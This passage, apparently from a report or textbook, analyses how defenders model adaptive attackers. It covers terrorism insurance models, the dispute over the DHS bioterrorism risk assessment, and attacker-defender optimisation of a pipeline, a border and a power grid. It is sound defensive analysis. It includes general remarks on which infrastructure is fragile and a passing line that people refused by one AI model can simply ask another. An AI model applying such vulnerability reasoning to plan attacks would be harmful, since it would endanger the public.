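These results are evidence against the idea that security merely moves crime around, but they concern large numbers of offenders, many of whom act on impulse and close to home. If three-quarters of burglars give up when a street gets better locks, its residents and their neighbours are better off. That average is little reassurance to a bank facing one determined group of hackers. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement near the original target, so they would probably miss an attacker who moved to another city or took up a different crime. Diffusion often depends on offenders not knowing exactly where the extra protection stops, and a group that studies its targets for months is more likely to find out.

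### Why an attacker might not switch

An attacker who has spent years learning one method cannot easily switch to another. A group that knows how to build bombs may know nothing about breaking into computers. It would have to recruit new people or train its own, and either could expose it to the police. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo gives the risk of exposure as one reason terrorists under pressure prefer ready-made weapons, since more people know about the plan when the weapon is complex, and any of them can give it away.

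Attackers may keep using a method out of habit after it stops working well. Others want to hit one particular target. A former employee with a grudge against one bank, for example, has no reason to attack the weaker bank across the street instead. A group may also depend on supporters who would not accept every kind of attack. Woo (2005) writes in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) could have killed many more people in its bombings in Britain but gave telephone warnings, partly because of its Catholic supporters.

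In the example of the invented bank, such costs can keep the attacker from switching. After the bank made withdrawals harder to provoke, an attack through withdrawals cost 21 and one through interest rates cost 14, so the attacker switched to interest rates. Now suppose the attacker knows how to spread rumours but would have to spend 8 learning to move financial markets. The interest-rate attack then costs 22, so withdrawals remain the better choice. The bank's defence has raised the cost of the cheapest attack from 7 to 21, rather than to 14, and an attacker with a budget of 20 can no longer afford either attack.

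Partial substitution therefore gives defenders more protection for their money than they would get against an attacker who switches freely. How much more depends on how easily the attacker can switch. Learning to handle explosives takes months, but someone refused by one AI model can put the same request to another within minutes.

Weighting scenarios by plausibility still fails, because the difficulty of switching methods affects attackers who have already invested in one. Someone planning a first attack has less to unlearn and can start with whatever looks easiest, including a scenario the defender dismissed as implausible.

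### Target choice in insurance models

Insurers have to price terrorism cover for buildings without waiting for better evidence on whether attackers switch targets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the modelling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS) built them a model designed by the mathematician Gordon Woo. RMS combined game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, with the judgement of senior US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002).

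Like Brown and Cox, Woo contrasts terrorism with earthquakes because a terrorist may seek out the weakest building in a region. The chance of an attack on a building therefore depends partly on how well it is protected.

The calculation in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* starts with experts, who rank cities in tiers and targets by type, such as skyscrapers, bridges and nuclear plants, according to their appeal to al-Qaeda. Woo assumes that each step down the ranking divides the appeal by a constant factor. For a target in city tier C and type class T, the appeal U is given by

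log U = k₀ − k₁C − k₂T

Defenders already guard the most attractive targets heavily, so one more guard makes less difference there than at a neglected target. Woo assumes that a small increase in defence reduces the attacker's chance of success by an amount proportional to U^(−λ), where λ is positive.

The attacker then chooses targets at random, but with probabilities that leave the defender nothing to gain by moving guards from one target to another. For that to hold, the probability of an attack, multiplied by the target's appeal and by the effect of a little more defence, must be the same everywhere. If P is the probability that the attacker picks a target, it follows that

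P ∝ U^(λ − 1), or log P = a − b₁C − b₂T

where b₁ = (λ − 1)k₁, b₂ = (λ − 1)k₂ and a is a constant.

Suppose λ is 1.5 and one target has four times the appeal of another. Under Woo's rule, terrorists attack the more appealing target twice as often, because 4 to the power of 0.5 is 2. If they chose in proportion to appeal alone, they would attack it four times as often, so some of the risk has moved to the less appealing target. This happens only when λ is between 1 and 2. Below 1, the least attractive targets would be the most likely to be attacked, and above 2, protection would push attacks towards the most attractive ones.

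This plausibility ranking accounts only roughly for the attacker's choice. The final equation does not separately include how well a particular building is protected. If a skyscraper's owner closes the road in front of it, its probability stays the same until an analyst changes the ranking or the parameters, because its city and type have not changed. The formula describes how attacks would be spread once both sides had settled into their strategies, and gives little information about the months after a defence changes.

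In Woo's model, terrorists can also wait for security to relax instead of switching targets. In a simplified version, major attacks succeed only while security is relaxed, and each success brings a period of strict security. If terrorists take an average of one year to succeed after security relaxes, and strict security lasts two years, a major attack succeeds every three years on average. Keeping security strict for four years lengthens the average interval to five years.

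### What insurers can check

Engineers can test a terrorism model's damage estimates against experiments and past bombings, because explosives behave the same way whoever sets them off. In August 2003 a car bomb exploded about 25 metres from the entrance of the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta. Woo reports that blast modelling suggested the damage would have cost one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance, which gives hotel owners a reason to keep cars away from the door.

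The frequency of attacks is much harder to estimate. Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist, told a US House subcommittee in 2014 that estimating it accurately was "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible in many circumstances", according to the finance magazine CFO. A separate dispute over the US bioterrorism risk assessment concerns whether anyone should assign probabilities to attacks at all. Powers and Shen (2009), in *Colonel Blotto in the War on Terror*, built a different game in which terrorists and defenders divide their forces among targets. Their results for single attacks were consistent with Woo's account of substitution, so the idea does not depend on one set of equations, though both models could still be wrong about terrorists.

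Major attacks are too rare to test how well a model predicts the choice of targets, and each one changes the security of the targets that remain. If the model makes one class of target twice as likely as another, testing it would take a long list of attacks, which should contain about twice as many on the first class. Woo expects the record to improve as it comes to include failed and foiled plots as well as successful ones, but terrorists may also change how they choose targets. Clauset (2010) found that Palestinian groups' strategic behaviour responded to public support, competition between groups and expected countermeasures, and that these responses often varied considerably over time, so parameters that fit one decade may not fit the next.

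The insurers' evidence for substitution consists mostly of individual cases, some much stronger than others. In November 2003, bombers in Istanbul struck the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC. Woo reports that terrorists had also scouted the US embassy there, which had moved to a more secure site, and that its security put them off. In this case, there is evidence that they considered the harder target first. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) presents the 2005 London bombings as substitution because the bombers attacked public transport rather than a well-defended government building. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that they ever planned to attack a government building.

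Woo also cites the $1.2 billion spent on security for the 2004 Athens Olympics as evidence that strong protection deters attackers. But the absence of an attack doesn't show whether terrorists went elsewhere, gave up or had never planned one. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to know when protection changed and how often alternative targets were attacked before and after, which is why the airport studies remain useful despite their age.

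## The dispute over the US bioterrorism risk assessment

Insurers can at least test a model's damage estimates against past bombings, but there had been very few biological attacks when the US government set out to rank biological weapons by the danger they posed. In 2004 a presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat regularly, with the first assessment due by January 2006. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) reports that DHS considered three methods and settled mainly on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA had worked well for nuclear power stations, where the probabilities describe equipment that may break, but most of the probabilities in the DHS version described decisions that terrorists might make.

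### An event tree of terrorists' choices

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each step into the possible next events. Each path through the tree is one scenario. Suppose a group planning an attack picks a certain kind of building with probability 0.2, picks a certain germ with probability 0.1 and escapes the police with probability 0.5. That path has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. If such an attack would kill 1,000 people, the path adds 10 expected deaths to the risk from that germ.

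DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The assessment's tree had 17 stages and covered 28 biological agents (germs and toxins), according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the council's 2008 report. At five stages, the authorities had a chance to detect or stop the attack. The terrorists decided the other 12, including how often to attack, what to attack and which agent to use.

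Experts supplied a probability for every branch, with a range to show how unsure they were. DHS then analysed each agent in its own tree, the smallest with 1,184 scenarios and the largest with 192,928. A typical scenario had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion but would kill tens of thousands of people, so an agent's risk was the sum of many tiny contributions. To allow for the experts' uncertainty, a computer generated 500 versions of each tree with slightly different probabilities.

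The assessment's main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths. An agent could rank high because it was deadly or because the experts expected terrorists to choose it, and the ranking did not show which. The experts' expectations could matter a lot, since the three agents they thought most likely had a combined 80% chance of selection. The Council's committee wanted DHS to print the selection probabilities next to the risks so that readers could judge both.

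### The National Research Council's objections

The committee's main complaint was that DHS had asked experts for the probabilities of terrorists' choices when it should have calculated them. In a problem this complex, the committee wrote, these probabilities should be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

If scientists discovered that the germ in the example above was ten times deadlier than anyone thought, the path's contribution would rise from 10 expected deaths to 100. But the probability that terrorists pick this germ would stay at 0.1, even though the discovery might persuade them to pick it. Similarly, if the government stockpiled a vaccine, the expected deaths in the tree would fall but the probability that terrorists pick the germ would not change. An expert could in principle allow for this in the original estimate, but only by working through the terrorists'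 whole decision in advance. The committee saw no evidence that the experts had done so.

Other objections concerned arithmetic and presentation. DHS had divided every result by the total risk, so that the 28 agents' risks added up to 1. If a cheap germ detector cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, the figures in the ranking would stay the same. DHS also gained little by drawing its 500 versions of each tree, because the overall distribution of deaths depends only on the average probability of each branch.

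The assessment used a wrong formula for repeated attacks. If attackers who have succeeded once have a chance λ of getting away with each further attack, they can expect to carry out 1/(1 − λ) attacks in total, which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement from Battelle, the research contractor that worked on the assessment, gave 91.

A later chapter of the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggested several ways to treat terrorists as people with aims. DHS could model each of their choices in the tree as a decision made to cause the most damage from that point on. It could use game theory or an optimisation model like those military analysts had built for infrastructure. It could also ask a red team to play the terrorists. The committee considered red teaming a fairly cheap way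 for officials to learn what they had overlooked, though it would not tell them how to divide a budget between defences.

The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected the faults. This was much harsher than its interim report of 2007, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had received the full assessment only after the interim report. DHS (2008) disputed this in a detailed reply, saying it had sent copies to the chair and another member in October 2006.

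DHS also rejected most of the technical complaints. It said that senior officials had wanted relative risks and that it could easily remove the division by the total. It accepted one of the alleged mathematical errors but said that this error had not affected the results. It accused the committee of reviewing the wrong epidemic model, one proposed for the 2008 edition. Both sides have a point about relative risk. Officials who only want to know which agent to study first can use a ranking without units, but anyone deciding how much to spend on biodefence cannot. All of these faults could be repaired without changing the basic method, but resolving the complaint about terrorists' choices would require changing it.

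### Replacing probabilities with decisions

Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, then co-wrote *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010), a journal article that compares ordinary PRA with a model in which the defender and the attacker take turns to decide. In a summary published by Newswise, Parnell said that treating the attacker's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and "may underestimate the risk".

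An invented example with three agents shows how both can happen. The experts have estimated how likely terrorists are to use each one.

| Agent | Expected deaths if used | Experts' probability of use | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 60% | 60 |

PRA ranks agent 2 highest and gives a total of 280 expected deaths. Terrorists who know the death tolls and want the highest will use agent 1 and kill 1,000. The PRA total is a weighted average of the three tolls, so it cannot exceed the largest. It is too low for such attackers unless the experts are certain that the attackers will use agent 1.

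The choice of method can also change what the government buys. Suppose it can afford one drug. A drug for agent 1 would cut deaths from an attack with that agent from 1,000 to 200, and a drug for agent 2 would cut them from 400 to 100. With the experts' probabilities, the first drug saves 80 lives on average and the second saves 90, so the government buys the second. But terrorists who want the most deaths will still use agent 1 and kill 1,000 people. If the government buys the first drug, the most they can kill is 400, with agent 2.

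DHS reasonably replied that terrorists can always choose the deadliest option only if they know which one it is. It pointed out that its own models, after a decade of work, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. Terrorists choose based on how many deaths they expect to cause, and DHS had hardly any information about those expectations. Terrorists' aims may also be too complicated to reduce to a number of deaths.

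The committee had acknowledged that its approach would give a conservative estimate. If the terrorists want something other than the most deaths, it argued, the defender will do better than the model predicts. This is true in the example, where no agent can kill more than 400 people if the first drug is in stock, whatever the terrorists know or want. But the drug that limits the worst case is not always the best one to buy. If the terrorists wrongly believe that agent 1 would not work and are determined to use agent 2, 400 people die with the first drug in stock and only 100 with the second.

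### The case for keeping the experts' probabilities

The fullest published defence of PRA, by Ezell and colleagues, came from people close to the assessment. Co-author Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS. DHS had also commissioned Barry Ezell and another co-author, Detlof von Winterfeldt, to write a note on the subject for its reply to the National Research Council. The critics were just as involved, since the Council lists Parnell, Gerald Brown and Tony Cox as members of its committee.

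Ezell and colleagues argue that intelligence agencies are among the best sources of information about terrorists, because they follow what real groups want and can do. A model that derives every choice from an assumed goal makes little use of that information. DHS had similarly told the committee that analysts considered the terrorists' objectives when they gave their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, agreed at a meeting that an analyst could do this. The documents the committee saw suggested that most of the experts for the 2006 assessment worked at Battelle, although intelligence analysts may have supplied the judgements about terrorists.

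Ezell and colleagues also prefer numbers to the vague wording of many intelligence reports. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The State Department took this to mean that an attack was quite unlikely. Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, had meant odds of 65-35 in favour. When Kent asked the other authors, their odds ranged from 80-20 in favour to 80-20 against. Using numbers would have revealed the disagreement, which is an advantage, but would not have shown whose odds were right.

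Most of the later criticism of Ezell and colleagues concerned their argument about terrorists who adapt. They accept that terrorists adapt, but say that experts can estimate probabilities given today's defences and should estimate them again when the defences change. They argue that all probabilities depend on what experts currently know, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and an earthquake or a failing machine.

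Estimating the probabilities again can work. Suppose the experts in the three-agent example expect terrorists to drop whichever agent the government has a drug for and turn to the deadliest of the others. If the government buys the drug for agent 2, that agent's 30% probability moves to agent 1, and the expected death toll rises from 280 with no drug to 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 100 = 460. If it buys the drug for agent 1, that agent's 10% moves to agent 2, and the expected toll falls to 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 100 = 220. With these new estimates, PRA leads to the same choice of drug as the model in which terrorists want the most deaths.

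But the government needs the new estimates before it spends the money, and it needs a separate set for each drug it is considering. Ezell and colleagues write about reassessing once a defence is in place, and suggest showing the new risks alongside the old ones because it is hard to tell whether terrorists have noticed a defence or changed their plans. The DHS tree could require more than 5,000 probabilities for a single agent. Revising the relevant ones for every combination of defences would take experts an enormous amount of work, and those who tire of the questions may leave most of their answers unchanged.

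DHS offered two further pieces of evidence, both weaker than they first appear. In a letter that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, von Winterfeldt and Ezell reported the views of seven leading risk analysts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods without dropping PRA. But the seven were commenting on PRA in general and may not have known the DHS assessment. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis it had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement supports the calculations, but both analyses came from DHS and could share mistakes about terrorists.

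### What became of the assessment

DHS continued the assessment. It said in a notice that it would include "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future editions, which it planned to produce every two years. It had already made some changes for the 2008 edition and planned to look at other kinds of model from the 2009 financial year. It kept relative risks, using an improved formula that Pollock had helped to devise before the committee advised against using them.

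Outsiders could not easily judge how much had changed. According to the National Research Council's summary, the committee could consider only briefings on the 2008 edition and had no draft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, expected DHS to classify the results and complained that even the method and assumptions of the first assessment were not public. Two years later, Ezell and colleagues wrote that the assessment had added new tools over time, but they still defended using experts' probabilities as an input.

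The obvious reason for secrecy is that a ranking of biological weapons could help someone choose one. But secrecy also prevents the kind of checking that found the faulty formula. The committee thought ordinary peer review would almost certainly have caught the problems earlier.

### What an attacker can find out before choosing

Brown and Cox took up the argument again in 2011, criticizing the "no fundamental difference" passage. The earlier example of the invented bank covered their attackers who read the defender's ranking and, by acting on it, make it wrong or right. Most of their paper is about attackers who never see the ranking.

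One example concerns patience. Analysts often write terrorism risk as

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

Brown and Cox point out that the middle term depends on when the attacker chooses to strike. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely each day to be anything between 0 and 100%. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50% will strike after two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% will strike after ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. The target and its guards are the same in both cases, so an analyst who studies only the target cannot estimate that term.

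Their main example has two targets, A and B. Everyone initially agrees that an attack on A would have a 30% chance of success and an attack on B a 60% chance. The attacker can carry out only one attack, wants only to succeed, and may be able to do some research first. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either target to 200,000. The defences don't change the attack's chance of success, so the attacker has no reason to respond to them.

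If the attacker cannot do any research, B is the obvious choice and the defender should protect it heavily. Now suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.6 for B's city and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for A's. Protecting B heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both lightly saves (0.6 + 0.12) × 800,000 = 576,000.

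The table gives the expected deaths in millions. In the last row, the attacker can research both targets and chooses A if both attacks would work, as Brown and Cox assume.

| Attacker can research | Chance of attack on A / B | No defence | A heavily | B heavily | Both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| B only | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.612 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
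| Both | 0.3 / 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.342 | 0.144 |

Research matters only if it could change which option the attacker chooses. Suppose research could only move B's chance of success from 60% to either 40% or 80%, and A's from 30% to either 25% or 35%. B would still be the better option whatever the attacker found, so the defender should still concentrate on B.

The advantage of splitting the defence also depends on how well light protection works. If it left 300,000 dead instead of 200,000, splitting would lead to 216,000 expected deaths when the attacker can research only B, compared with 180,000 if B were heavily defended. Brown and Cox have shown that concentrating on the more likely target can be a mistake, which refutes it as a general rule, but they have not shown that defenders should usually spread their money.

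### Is a well-informed attacker less dangerous?

Brown and Cox draw the surprising conclusion from the last row that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both targets, because the attacker may then learn that neither attack would work and decide not to attack. This happens 28% of the time, while in the other two cases the attacker always attacks.

But by their own numbers, research increases expected deaths even though it reduces the number of attacks. With no research and no defence, the attacker chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.6 million lives. With research on both, the attacker strikes only when success is certain, which happens 72% of the time, and the expected loss rises to 0.72 million. Research prevents only attacks that would have failed, and it lets the attacker switch to A on some occasions when B would have failed.

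The same is true under either defence a sensible defender would choose. The loss rises from 0.06 million to 0.342 million if the defender protects B heavily, and from 0.12 million to 0.144 million if the defender protects both lightly. Research on both targets lowers the loss only if the defender has protected A heavily, and only because the attacker happens to prefer A when both would work.

The claim could hold if failed attacks also did serious harm. When the attacker cannot do any research, 40% of attacks fail. Without any defence, each failed attack would have to kill more than 300,000 people for this attacker to be more dangerous than an informed one. Brown and Cox also suggest, more convincingly, that a defender can sometimes deter an attack by revealing that it would fail. This helps most when the attacker has no other attack to try.

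### Preparing for the worst expected loss

A defender who does not know what the attacker can research does not know which row of the table applies. Brown and Cox think it is a mistake to force an expert to settle on one set of attack probabilities in this situation. They recommend listing all the sets that fit what the defender knows, which they call an uncertainty set, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In symbols, the defender chooses d to solve

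minimise over d the maximum over u in U of L(d, u)

where U is the list of possibilities and L(d, u) is the expected loss with defence d if possibility u is the true one. In the example, the worst loss is 0.612 million with heavy defence of A, 0.342 with heavy defence of B and 0.144 with light defence of both. The rule therefore chooses to split.

Splitting protects against an attacker who can do research, but if the attacker can't do any, it leads to 60,000 more deaths than heavy defence of B would. If the attacker can research either both targets or neither, a defender willing to estimate the chance q that it can research both could compare the two options. Expected deaths would be 0.06 + 0.282q million under heavy defence of B and 0.12 + 0.024q million under splitting, so splitting is better when q is above about 23%. If the attacker could research B at most, the chance that it can do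 so would have to exceed 62.5% for splitting to be better.

Brown and Cox's rule does not use q, so a defender following it would split the budget even if there were only a 1% chance that the attacker could research both targets. Splitting in that case would add about 57,000 expected deaths. The rule also depends heavily on which possibilities are listed, and adding a far-fetched one with a very high loss may determine how the whole budget is spent. The rule makes most sense when experts cannot give even a rough value for q, or when light protection of everything is nearly as good as heavy protection of one thing.

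### When past attacks point to the wrong weakness

The last of their examples uses made-up records of past attacks. The defender has seen 1,100 attacks of type A, of which 46% succeeded, and 1,011 of type B, of which 11% succeeded, so type A looks like the weak point. The defender does not know that some attackers belong to a well-trained elite and the rest are ordinary members.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
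|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both the elite and the ordinary members. It looks harder in the combined figures only because ordinary members, who usually fail, made nearly all the type B attacks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

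Suppose the defender strengthens defences against type A until every attacker switches to type B. Based on the combined figures, we would expect the overall success rate to fall to 11%. But if each group keeps its own success rate, the elite will succeed in about 919 of 1,011 attacks and the ordinary members in 110 of 1,100. The defender's spending will then have raised the overall rate from 29% to 49%.

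If the elite knew that type B worked 91% of the time, though, it is odd that they chose type A in all but 11 of their attacks. Perhaps they valued a type A success more, in which case the defender should not compare the two types by success rates alone. Or perhaps good opportunities for type B were rare and the elite took them when they came. In that case, they could not all switch to type B and still succeed 91% of the time, and the defender's mistake would do less damage than it appears from the table.

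A PRA analyst who knew about the two groups could add a branch for them to the event tree, and the reversal would disappear. Without that information, the calculation fails however careful the arithmetic is. The same can happen in medicine, where a treatment may look worse than it is because doctors give it to the sickest patients. A diligent researcher can usually find out how sick the patients were, but terrorists try to conceal who their best people are.

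### Estimating what attackers know

The committee was right that DHS should not choose defences using attack probabilities that stay the same whatever it buys. Ezell and colleagues largely concede this when they ask experts to reassess the probabilities. DHS was right that real terrorists do not always know the deadliest option. Its critics also accept much of PRA. Parnell and colleagues still want to use it to estimate attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the harm an attack would cause. Experts can estimate these without predicting an attacker's decision. The committee's main objection therefore did not justify abandoning the whole assessment, although the committee had other reasons for advising this.

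Researchers still disagree about what experts should be asked to estimate. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly how likely each attack is, particularly when attackers adapt to the defence. With methods that combine decision analysis and game theory, experts can instead estimate what attackers want and believe, and the analyst can then work out what they would do against each defence.

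In the three-agent example, suppose the experts think there is a 25% chance that the terrorists know the true death tolls. Otherwise, the terrorists believe that agent 1 does not work and use whichever of the others seems deadlier. If the government buys the drug for agent 1, informed and uninformed terrorists both use agent 2 and kill 400 people. If it buys the drug for agent 2, informed terrorists use agent 1 and kill 1,000, while uninformed ones can kill only 100. The expected toll is then 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 100 = 325, so the drug for agent 2 is the better choice, as it is whenever the chance that the terrorists know the true tolls is below one in three.

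The experts still supply a probability, but it describes the terrorists' knowledge. The calculation then produces the probability of an attack with each agent, as the committee wanted, and this probability changes with the drug. The government can compare many drugs without asking the experts for new probabilities each time, provided that the terrorists' knowledge stays the same.

It may not stay the same, because terrorists who find that agent 2 has become much less useful have a reason to reconsider agent 1. If more than one in nine of the uninformed groups then discovered that agent 1 worked, the expected toll with the second drug would exceed 400, and the first drug would have been the better purchase.

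## Attacker-defender models of an oil reserve, a border and a power grid

Defenders who cannot tell how much attackers know can plan for attackers who know everything. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, did this for pipelines, borders and power grids. They included Gerald Brown, who later wrote the critique of PRA with Cox. The school's models need no estimate of how likely an attack is. Analysts use them to find the most damaging attack that a group of a given size could carry out, and then the defence that would minimise the damage from such an attack.

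### Three decisions in a row

Engineers who design for accidents already search for scenarios in which a system would fail. Operators consider a power grid robust if it can survive the loss of any single component, as Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) explain in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*. Analysts of transport systems and power plants look for the sets of failures most likely to cause a breakdown, and accept the design if the combined probability of those sets is low enough. Brown and his colleagues object that these sets may have nothing in common with the ones an attacker would find.

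Suppose a city needs 12 units of fuel a day and has three pipelines, one that can carry 8 units a day and two that can carry 6 each. Losing any one of them causes no shortage. If each breaks down on 1% of days, independently of the others, at least two are out of service on about 3 days in 10,000. But a group that can destroy two pipelines can cause a shortage whenever it likes. It does the most damage by destroying the large pipeline and one of the small ones, which leaves the city 6 units short each day.

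An attacker-defender model has two levels, because the attacker moves first and the system's operator then responds:

max over x in X of ( min over y in Y(x) of c·y )

Here y lists the operator's decisions, such as how much fuel to send through each pipeline, and c lists what each decision costs, including a penalty for demand that the operator cannot meet. The attack plan x has a 1 for every component the attacker destroys and a 0 for every other. X is the set of attacks the group has the people and weapons to carry out, and Y(x) is the set of decisions still open to the operator after attack x. The operator runs what is left at the lowest possible cost. The attacker foresees this and picks the attack that makes that lowest cost as high as possible. Destroying the busiest pipeline therefore doesn't help the attacker if the fuel can take another route at the same cost.

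Military analysts worked on such problems long before 2001. In 1955, two of them studied how to cut the Soviet rail network to stop supplies from reaching eastern Europe, according to *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011). A defender can use the same calculation to find weak points in its own network.

Adding the defender's investment gives a third level:

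min over w in W of ( max over x in X(w) of ( min over y in Y(w, x) of c·y ) )

The defence plan w lists what the defender protects or builds, and W is the set of plans within the budget. X(w) and Y(w, x) are the attacker's and operator's options once the defence is in place. If the city can protect one pipeline, it should choose the large one. The attacker will then destroy both small ones and leave the city 4 units short. If the city protects a small pipeline instead, the attacker will destroy the other two and leave it 6 units short.

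Real systems have too many combinations to check by hand like this. With 69 power lines, there are more than 860,000 ways to choose four to attack and over 8 billion ways to choose eight to protect. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) describes a shortcut. A computer finds the worst attack on a trial defence and adds it to a list. It then looks for a defence that does well against every attack on the list, finds the worst attack on that defence, and repeats the process. The search ends when the newest attack does no more damage to the current defence than the worst attack already on the list.

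### An oil reserve, a border and a test grid

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores crude oil in underground caverns for emergencies. Brown and colleagues studied its Louisiana section with the two-level model, measuring damage as the drop in maximum output. They compared three levels of defence as the number of components the attacker could destroy increased. With no defence, a very small attack stopped the flow completely. When the defender protected a connected "backbone" of components, the attacker had to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half. Guarding a wide zone around each storage site preserved three-quarters of the capacity regardless of the number of attacks. The backbone is effective because its parts connect the storage sites to many alternative routes, which an analyst who scored each component separately could easily miss.

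In the model of a stretch of the Mexican border near Yuma, Arizona, the defender moves first and a single infiltrator then picks a route. The infiltrator has some probability of passing each part of a route undetected, and the chance of getting through is the product of these probabilities. If a route has three parts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the infiltrator gets through about 65% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a computer can find the safest route much as a navigation system finds the shortest. The defender spends its budget to make the infiltrator's safest route as dangerous as possible.

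With no new security, the chance of detection on that route was 4%. Adding a checkpoint, an observation post, road patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible to the infiltrator, raised it only to 7%, and a second checkpoint raised it to 11%. But when the defender hid one sensor field and set up two surprise roadblocks on the route that had been safest, the chance rose to 60%. Brown and colleagues put little trust in the absolute figures but consider the comparison plausible. They also expect infiltrators to discover the trick eventually, because the two sides meet repeatedly. The 60% chance therefore holds only while infiltrators keep using the old route.

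The third application used all three levels on a research test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, at a penalty of $1,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. The best defence reduced this to $421,028, although it protected only two of the four lines in the original attack. With that defence in place, the worst attack cut four other lines.

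A cautious planner might instead protect all four lines hit in the worst attack, then spend the rest of the budget as well as possible. When Brown and colleagues tested this rule, the attacker's next choice cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than under the best defence. Anyone who has just seen the results of a stress test could easily make this mistake, even if the test correctly identified the attacker's first choice.

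The same reasoning counts against ranked lists of things to protect. A planner with a list protects the first item, then the second, until the money runs out. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck and puts it in the centre. If the town could afford two, it would do better to station them at two other locations. No ranking of locations can produce both plans, because a ranking that puts the centre first for one truck would also include it for two.

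### What the red teams found

The researchers tried out many of their models with red teams of military officers studying at the school. A team gathered information about a real system from public sources, built a model with the researchers' help and looked for the worst attack. There were about 70 case studies by 2006, and Alderson and colleagues counted more than 150 exercises by 2011.

Attackers could sometimes do more damage than the researchers would have predicted, and sometimes less. The best targets were not always the obvious ones. Road networks held up remarkably well, while fuel pipeline and storage systems were very fragile. Supply chains were fragile too, because companies had removed every route they did not need. If only one route connects each pair of points, breaking any link cuts the network in two. Companies could sometimes fix this cheaply by adding a few alternative routes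 or moving their spare capacity.

Brown and colleagues also concluded that defenders should protect groups of components that matter together, rather than back up the least reliable ones. A reliability engineer has good reason to worry most about the parts that fail most often, but an attacker may prefer a component that has never failed, because its past reliability doesn't affect what happens when someone destroys it.

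In the exercises, teams often found everything they needed in public sources. This is the best evidence for assuming a well-informed attacker, although it shows only what trained officers could find with expert advice. The teams did not carry out any attacks, so the exercises do not show how well a real group would use the information. Researchers can check the operator's part of a model more thoroughly than the attacker's. Alderson and colleagues recommend using the models of power flow, water pressure or traffic that each industry already relies on, and they criticise studies that use a simplified map of a grid's connections to identify its weaknesses.

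### Dividing a budget between two sites

Many defenders have the simpler problem of dividing a budget among sites that do not depend on each other. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues solved it for both chance and an attacker in *Nature plays with dice* (2009), assuming that each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. They found that a defender against chance should concentrate money on the sites where it reduces the expected loss most, while a defender against an attacker should spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

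Suppose a hit would cause 100 in damage at site A and 80 at site B. Each unit of budget cuts the damage by 5 at A or by 4 at B, and the defender has 10 units. If a storm will hit one of the sites, with probability 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, a unit spent on A reduces the expected loss by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and a unit spent on B reduces it by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The defender should therefore spend all 10 units on B, which cuts the damage there to 40 and brings the expected loss to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58.

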